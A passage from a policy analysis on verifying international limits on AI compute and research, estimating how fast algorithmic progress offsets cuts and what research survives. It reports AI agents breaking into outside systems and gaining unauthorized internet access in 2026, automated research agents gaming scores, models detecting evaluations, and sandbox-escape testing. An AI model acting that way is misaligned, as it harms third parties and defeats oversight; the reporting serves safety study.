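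The secrecy objection is that neither government would let its rival read its companies' best ideas. AI Frontiers replies that the rival can get them anyway, because researchers change jobs and discuss their work with colleagues, spies bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can attack a company through its software or its suppliers. Inspection would therefore give away less than it first appears to. But an inspector with access to the code could read all of it immediately, while a spy has to find each secret and may get only part of it. A government with hidden chips could then use what its inspectors had learned. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and how much disclosure rivals would accept is a political question.

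The two routes work better together. AI Frontiers expects governments to develop technical checks during the slowdown, and some of those checks need people on site, for example to watch the operator record a chip's permitted work. In a staged reduction, human inspectors could verify the first, looser limits within months while engineers tested the technology that a 5 percent cap would require.

### Verifying limits on research

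Researchers cannot unlearn an efficient training method, so an agreement can at most discourage people from looking for new methods and stop them from using the ones they know.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures, five of which support compliance but are not verification in the usual sense. The table summarises the four groups.

| Target | Measures | Examples | Readiness | Main drawback |
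|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, surprise inspections | Mostly established | Someone has to talk or leave a trace |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, signed statements from staff | Mixed | Intrusive, and the simplest are easy to cheat |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of inference, lists of approved models | Mostly needs research | Cannot cover hidden chips |
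| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping algorithms secret, stopping models that can do AI research | Partial | Cannot show that nobody is continuing the research |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising ways to find covert projects. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding informants. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for an informant's family. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Other measures have weaker records. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but no member has ever done so. Lie detectors remain unreliable, though Scher thinks even a weak signal might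 help investigators decide where to look.

Scher prefers automated review for declared organisations. An AI system would read all the code and report only signs of forbidden research, so inspectors would not see the rest. The inspectors would need to know that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. Resident auditors, which American nuclear power plants have had since 1978, are a simpler alternative. Having several employees sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way would be cheaper still, but he doubts this would stop a competent cheater.

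He singles out the review of training code for unfamiliar methods among the checks on chips. Suppose a secret laboratory discovers a better algorithm on a few hidden chips. To benefit fully, it needs a large cluster, and inspectors watch nearly all of those. If they examine the code before every large run, they can ask where a new method came from. The review limits the use of the algorithm to the laboratory's hidden chips, although it does not prevent the discovery.

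This is also the best way to verify the fourth design, in which developers give up risky methods. Inspectors could check whether the code for a declared run used neuralese, and re-run part of the job to confirm that the developer had submitted the code it actually ran. At least on monitored chips, a ban on using a method is much easier to verify than a ban on research, because inspectors would not have to prove that nobody was studying the method.

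Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest remaining problem. He cites research which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to work out about half the innovations in two leading models, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The shortage of experts helps for now, because perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to track. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level.

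Automating AI research would remove much of the advantage that inspectors get from whistleblowers. Copies of an AI system could do the research on hidden chips, so a secret project would no longer need to recruit people who might report it. On declared chips, automation might make monitoring easier, since inspectors could read everything written by the AI systems doing the research without violating anyone's privacy.

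A government could also use the same powers to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assigns much of this work to domestic agencies, which would explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. That would keep foreign officials out of most laboratories, but rival governments would have to trust the agencies' reports or find another way to check them. Scher is uncertain whether countries could verify such restrictions and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

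### Proving that a model is gone

A limit on capability might require a developer to retire a model. Inspectors could use samdorey's method to confirm that the model is no longer in a cluster's memory, but there is no known method for proving that the developer has kept no copy elsewhere. A 1-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and inspectors cannot search every place in a country where a drive could be hidden.

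Testing the developer's other models would not be conclusive either. Scher suggests that inspectors look for unexplained gains in capability, which might indicate the use of forbidden methods or compute. But inspectors can only test models they can access, and some models now detect when they are being tested.

The parties can instead try to prevent anyone from running the retired model. Monitored chips might accept only models on an approved list, and inspectors could re-run samples of output to confirm that an approved model had produced them. Scher warns that the closest precedent, the software locks that publishers put on films and games, has a poor record. Locks on monitored chips would also not stop anyone from running the model on hidden chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A government that agrees to such a cut should assume that its rival still has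 every model the rival ever trained, and ask how many chips the rival could find to run them.

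## How quickly better algorithms cancel a cut

Even if both sides make a cut honestly and inspectors confirm it, researchers can undo it by finding methods that need less compute. Suppose a party keeps a fraction r of its compute and adds no chips, while its algorithmic efficiency multiplies by g each year. After t years, its effective compute is r × g^t times what it had before the cut. The party is back where it started when this product equals 1, which happens after:

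t = ln(1/r) ÷ ln(g) years

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 37.5% cut | 50% cut | 90% cut | 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.1 months | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 5.1 months | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.1 months | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 times | 1.9 months | 2.8 months | 9 months | 1.5 years |

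The 37.5 percent cut comes from the earlier example, in which a party exchanged old chips for fewer new ones and kept 62.5 percent of its capacity. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient in a year, the party's effective compute would then be about 1.9 times its level before the exchange (0.625 × 3). If they became 6 times as efficient, it would be 3.75 times that level.

If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a party that cuts only chips would have to give up two thirds of its remaining stock every year to keep its effective compute constant. If they become 6 times as efficient, it would have to give up five sixths. Even at the lower rate, it would have about 1 percent of its chips left after four years.

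### Where the estimates come from

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform and how much compute went into training them, but developers often keep the compute figure secret.

The long-standing estimate of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to 230 language models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. MIRI used the same rate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar guess, about fourfold a year, from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

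The 2024 study leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of progress. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the study, now calls that assumption clearly false and accepts that the true rate of progress could be much lower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher figure. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Their formula for a model's score on a test is:

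score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. They then related capability to F, the training compute in FLOP:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each Llama family, since these share one training recipe, and it averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

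This result depends heavily on k, and the estimate of k comes from just 12 models. One Llama family gives a rate of 4, another gives 20, and the range across all the models is 1 to 50. At a rate of 1, algorithms would never offset a cut, while at 50 they would offset a 90 percent cut in about 7 months.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures a narrower kind of progress, how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several capability levels, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median rate across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

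The rates for individual levels are noisy, ranging from 2 to 30,000 times a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, but nobody had made that much progress in a week. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic called the method unreliable and turned down the author's offer of a bet, but then volunteered a forecast of a 13-fold fall over the next year, which is not far from 20.

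Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation helps a developer match an existing model, but it does not by itself produce a better one.

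The catch-up rate therefore matters more for a fixed limit on training. At a threefold improvement each year, a developer kept to 10^24 FLOP would need about six years to match Grok 4. At the twentyfold rate that MIRI proposed a month after publishing its draft, the developer would need only about two. It could also learn from Grok 4 and similar models, which would stay in use.

Other estimates fall between these figures. Eli Lifland's best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* is 6.3 times a year. The Epoch article, which is the most recent broad review, suggests 10 when post-training is included, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives only 3, but that figure is based on the falling price of running models, so it is weak evidence about training.

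The answer also depends on the level of performance that researchers choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which looks at image recognition, explains that old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. To reach a hard target, the old methods might need an enormous amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to account for almost all the progress.

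### Why the formula may overstate the erosion

All these rates come from a period when compute was growing quickly, and that growth may have caused much of the rise in efficiency. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the connection takes the form of an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. As long as E grows at a steady rate, so does A, and the two can look like independent trends. But in this model, if the growth rate of experiment compute halves, the growth rate of efficiency eventually halves too.

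The simplest case sets both exponents to 1, so efficiency rises each year by an amount proportional to experiment compute. Suppose that at the moment of the cut, efficiency is 1 and growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. It is then rising by 1.1 a year (the natural logarithm of 3). If the party halves its experiment compute along with everything else and holds it there, efficiency rises by only 0.55 a year. It takes 1.8 years to reach 2 and offset the cut, compared with 7.6 months under the simple formula. After a 90 percent cut, efficiency rises by 0.11 a year and has to reach 10, which takes 82 years instead of 2.1.

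The 82-year estimate is not reliable enough to plan on, because the exponents are illustrative and Whitfill and colleagues assume that only a shortage of experiment compute limits progress. That assumption rules out AI systems doing research and speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. A government could also protect experiments and cut other uses of compute instead. But the calculation shows how much the case for deep cuts depends on whether experiments are the bottleneck. If they are, the effect of a deep cut could last many times longer than the formula suggests.

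### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the discoveries behind the rise in efficiency, which the 2024 study implied was about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an older network design) to transformers, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

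They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes to see how each improved with more compute. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size. But the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extending these trends to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of 352 times.

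Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, a gain that also depends on scale. All other changes multiplied it by 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this gain. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period, a factor of roughly 1.3 a year.

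The measured rate also depends on the method used for comparison. Many current models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each input. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. As developers train larger models of this kind, the models' efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer. A party that has just cut its chips already uses transformers, so it cannot gain again from abandoning LSTMs. Rates measured against older methods may therefore be a poor guide to how fast its current methods will improve.

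Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses a larger total from the same research, a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025. On those figures, efficiency doubled every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, better algorithms would cancel a 90 percent cut in about 3.6 years. It may take longer, since nearly all the gain at constant compute came from one change, the switch to transformers.

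The evidence has serious gaps. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusions about modern training extrapolate by a factor of about 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the difference. They also ran no experiments on data, which Epoch's author thinks may account for most of the progress. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay specialist companies large sums for more. In the year before Epoch's article, capability rose although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

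Finding a method can also take much less compute than benefiting from it. Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations used in two leading models and concluded that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The simple formula is probably reasonable for a cut of 20 or 50 percent, which would leave training runs and experiments near their present scale. It is less reliable for a limit such as 10^24 FLOP, which is hundreds of times below the largest runs. Methods that work better at larger scale would help less under that limit, so it might hold for years longer than the formula predicts.

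The same effect could make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 under a low limit might cut it by a factor of 100 in a much larger run. Researchers could publish it as a minor improvement, and nobody would know its full value until a country left the agreement and trained a large model.

### Limits that fall on a schedule

The parties could agree in advance to lower the training limit every year. If algorithmic efficiency multiplies by g each year, they have to divide the limit by g each year to keep the same capability out of reach. The table starts from a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

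| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 years |

Regulators don't have to test any models, but they have to predict g. If they plan for 3 and the true rate is 6, the limit is 8 times too high after three years. If the true rate is 2, the limit is more than 3 times stricter than necessary. Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to come in bursts, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. A smooth schedule could therefore be too strict for years and then suddenly too loose.

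A schedule would still have a political advantage over the procedure in MIRI's draft, under which either the United States or China could block a lower limit. With a schedule, the limit would fall unless both countries agreed to stop it, so a deadlock would lead to the lower, more cautious limit.

Lowering the limit to offset better algorithms would eventually make violations hard to detect. If the limit were divided by 6 each year, it would fall to 10^22 FLOP in less than three years, and the 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could then exceed it within weeks.

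### Limits tied to measured capability

Regulators could instead lower the limit when tests show that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model. They would not have to predict the rate of progress, but they would need reliable tests and access to models that developers have not released. They would also be reacting to progress that had already happened, and if efficiency grows sixfold a year, it rises by more than half in three months.

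Ho and colleagues tested how soon their capability scale would reveal a sudden acceleration in progress. They generated artificial test scores in which progress became 2, 4 or 8 times as fast, and looked for the change with a simple statistical method. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models accelerated. But it also reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, when the simulated progress was steady. They recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

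When applied to real scores, the method found that progress sped up in April 2024 to 1.95 times its earlier rate, just short of the chosen threshold of a doubling. A treaty that automatically lowered its limits whenever the rate of progress doubled would have left them unchanged, and the parties could have kept arguing over the choice of tests.

A single score can also miss the ability that matters. Anthropic's models did better on a coding test than expected from their overall scores, and worse on a test of geography from images. The coding result would matter much more to someone worried about automated AI research. Regulators would probably need separate tests for dangerous abilities, and they would have less data for each one.

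### Limits on algorithm research

MIRI's draft would also restrict research, which would slow efficiency gains instead of compensating for them afterwards. Regulators would then have to know which research matters before anyone has applied it at scale. This is particularly difficult for scale-dependent methods, which may look unremarkable in small experiments. If most progress comes from data, a ban on new algorithms would not prevent it, and regulators would also have to examine how developers collect and generate training material.

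Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains weaken MIRI's case for these restrictions. If efficiency grows much more slowly when compute stays constant, a fixed training limit would stay effective for longer by itself, and governments would have less need to control what researchers study.

By the same argument, research restrictions would work least well in *AI 2040*, which depends on them more than any other plan. In *AI 2040*, training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while governments try to hold algorithms back, and good ideas become harder to overlook as compute grows. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so any researcher who tried one would notice.

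Restrictions that only slowed research could still help a plan with falling limits. If they reduced the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the limit would take 11 years instead of 4.2 to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would have about seven more years to improve their methods for finding small sites.

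## How much research can continue with less compute

Less compute would slow the search for better algorithms, but it could also slow work that the parties want to keep. This includes safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable, and research in other fields that uses finished AI systems to analyse data, design molecules or write code. Both compete with capability research for chips, but they need different things.

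| Kind of work | Experiments | Large models | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Many small tests, then larger ones to check that a method still helps at scale | Needed to benefit fully from methods that improve with scale | Do a growing share of the work |
| Safety research | Small ones for known problems, longer or larger ones for problems that appear only in stronger models | Existing models are enough for many questions | Can already run some projects |
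| Science that uses existing AI | Little AI training, except for specialised systems | One good finished model | The finished model is the assistant |

### Where developers use their compute now

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, in twelve-month periods that ended in 2025. The rest paid for experiments, model-generated training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Most of this other work could continue under a limit that affected only the largest runs.

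OpenAI's recent growth gives a rough idea of how much research a smaller fleet can support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company's fleet at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A 78 percent cut from the 2025 level would have returned the fleet to its size one year earlier, and a 94 percent cut to its size two years earlier. OpenAI did a great deal of research with both of those smaller fleets. But its models were smaller then, and it may already have found the easier improvements.

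How much research can continue also depends on which uses of compute a developer cuts. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, on Epoch's reading of reported figures. Anthropic devotes a larger share to its own work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its model Claude. Measured by cost, Anthropic could have cut its compute by two-thirds and still served all its customers. Cutting one-third without affecting research would have meant giving up its revenue.

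### How much compute past discoveries needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how many past discoveries strict compute limits would have prevented. The study examined 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, or their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some papers gave too little information to determine one figure or the other.

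About half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half would also have fitted under a limit of 8 H100s. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight older GPUs. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed could repeat them in 28 hours. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone use 250 times that much compute in one training run without reporting it.

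The two caps would stop different innovations. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, in many cases because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, the developers of ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many GPUs, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

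Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, so these discoveries took more compute than the figures show. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economise, so they may have used more than they needed. The count also gives every innovation equal weight. If the half that a cap would have ruled out contained the most valuable ones, progress would have slowed by much more than half.

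The compute used to develop innovations that needed a significant amount of it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the hardware by about 2.1. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. But a developer that kept 50,000 H100-equivalents for capability research, as in the earlier example of a 5 percent share, could still run 50 such projects at once. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments would probably have to combine compute caps with other measures, as MIRI's draft does.

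### Whether researchers can replace compute

Researchers with fewer chips could design each experiment more carefully, and AI systems might soon do much of that thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this could go. They used a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

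K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies use 2 percent more compute per researcher. A value above 1 means labour can largely make up for missing compute, and a value near 0 means extra labour is useless without more compute.

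Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. One version of the model gave 2.58 and the other −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The table shows how much research effort would remain after a compute cut for different values, as a percentage of its level before the cut. This example assumes that compute and labour have equal weight.

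| σ | Compute cut by 50% | Compute cut by 90% | Compute cut by 90%, ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 46% | 354% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The last column matters most if AI systems can do research. Under the high estimate, a developer that lost nine tenths of its research compute but had ten times as much labour would get more research done than before. Under the low estimate, the extra labour would achieve nothing.

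The two versions give different results because they define the research input differently. The version that gave 2.58 uses raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade, and companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of spending fell. Buyers behave this way when they can replace an expensive input with a cheap one.

In the version that gave −0.10, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Labour's share of spending still fell, so companies were spending relatively more on these experiments even as their price rose relative to wages, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

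The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. They acknowledge that this in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which could badly distort the low estimate. Wu's later work with Denain implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. A constant error in the ratio would not affect them, because the method allows for fixed differences between companies.

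Suppose an agreement that limits the size of models cuts both a developer's research compute and its largest permitted run by 90 percent. The developer could then run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because the frontier would have moved down too. Even under the pessimistic version, research effort on models of the new size would not fall. There would be a loss only if the developer still wanted to improve on the large models it built before the cut.

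Later theoretical work leaves the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour and explicitly leaves out a shortage of experiment compute.

### Chinese developers under export controls

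American limits on chip sales have forced Chinese companies to do research with much less compute than their American rivals. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the twelve months Denain and Wu examined, and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, roughly 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. Both Chinese companies still released a series of models. DeepSeek also developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for its V3 model, though that count may be high because developers tend to cite their own work. Barnett expects the limits to do little to slow algorithmic progress in China, because the country probably already has enough hardware.

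It is harder to identify what the controls prevented, because nobody knows what these companies would have built with more chips. The companies probably got less out of the chips they had. Denain and Wu assumed in their estimates that the companies used NVIDIA's H800, which has the same rated speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips.

Chinese companies could also learn from competitors that had more compute. A follower can read published papers, study a rival's model or train on its output, and so skip many of the leader's experiments. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent does not, and MiniMax's share drops to about the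 same level when its Hailuo models are excluded.

In a mutual reduction, nobody would be far ahead with much more compute, so there would be fewer new discoveries to copy. The AI Futures Project expects even a slowdown by the United States alone to hold China back somewhat, because China would have fewer American discoveries to copy. Existing models would remain available to learn from, but no new ones would be added.

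Export controls also differ from a staged reduction because no Chinese company declared a baseline or gave up chips it already had. Companies kept adding hardware, some of it smuggled, and MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud providers. The Chinese case is good evidence that skilled researchers can make progress with little compute while others use far more, but weak evidence about what would happen if everyone's compute shrank.

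### What safety research needs

Safety researchers disagree about whether they are short of compute or people. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety work needs a lot of compute, for experiments or to monitor AI systems while they run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck, because the field has far more promising ideas than people to test them. If they are right, a cut in chips would do little harm to safety research, as long as enough remained for modest experiments.

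The most detailed recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which they first published under the stronger title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users' false beliefs, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way to retrain a small open model, train it for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and receive a score on three to five safety tests. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

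The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to find a method that beat the best human idea. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

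This work needed very little compute for training. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which at half an hour each comes to about 800 GPU-hours. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so at 40 percent of rated speed the total is:

800 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 12 percent of what MIRI's draft would allow in a single unreported run. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so a team of five working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000. (Neither figure includes the compute for scoring the models.) But the agents ran on a frontier model, which took far more compute to create. A country that kept its existing models could do this research after a very deep cut in chips, but it would lose these agents if it retired its strongest models.

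Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable, tested more than 50 sets of training data on it in about 60 hours. The best set had only 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This work requires access to a frontier model but not a large training run.

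The results apply to faults that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and that researchers might need many such runs to detect a fault reliably. Each attempt at a fix would then take far more than half an hour on one GPU.

More compute would not solve the problem of automated researchers cheating or making mistakes. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, mostly agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more concerned about honest mistakes. Much safety research requires judgements that nobody can easily check, so automated researchers might argue convincingly that a new system is safe while making an error that neither they nor humans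 notice. A party that relied on AI assistants to replace lost compute would be more exposed to such errors in areas where no good test exists.

### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their AI agents broke into outside computer systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three break-ins during the company's own evaluations and another incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several.

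OpenAI let work continue if it met new security rules. In August, the company wrote that some training and testing of its Astra models met them, while a significant number of jobs remained paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. It moved safety and alignment jobs first. The company paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on October 1. Security research continued during this pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

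Anthropic paused the reinforcement-learning environments it considered riskier, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. OODA Loop reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pause, though some environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguard and security work. Gizmodo says these moves began in early April, before the July disclosures, and quotes Anthropic as saying that the effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

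The pauses show that a developer can stop one kind of training at short notice and prioritize safety work, but they provide little evidence about research with less compute. Neither company is reported to have given up any chips, and pausing some jobs frees capacity for others. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, without a baseline that outsiders could check. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but they had not verified the company's repairs. A few weeks is also too short to affect how fast researchers discover better algorithms, and neither company has published figures on how much research it lost.

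### Science that uses existing AI

A scientist who uses a finished model needs little more than inference chips. Some projects also train specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Institute for Progress gives AlphaFold as an example of what companies could develop if they moved compute and staff away from the riskiest automated research. Capping the share of compute used for capability research would therefore probably help science in the short run.

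A cut in the total number of chips could hurt scientific research. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. If the company lost chips and passed part of the loss on to customers, scientists would have to compete with banks and software firms for the remaining compute, and prices would probably rise. A government could reserve capacity for research, as it could for safety, but none of the four designs reserves any for science.

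Better inference methods would offset some of the lost compute. Anthropic told customers that its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, partly because its price is lower and partly because it is more efficient. If efficiency accounted for all of the difference, a laboratory could do the same work after losing about 40 percent of its chips.

Science would lose more from not having better models, and the loss would grow each year. The Institute for Progress warns that slower progress could delay new cures for diseases. Keeping the present models is also risky, because some of their abilities are both useful and dangerous. The institute cites research in which available models designed working viral genomes. Cutting chips while leaving these models in use would not remove that danger.

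### The research that survives could undo the cut

| Design | Capability research | Safety research | Science that uses existing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
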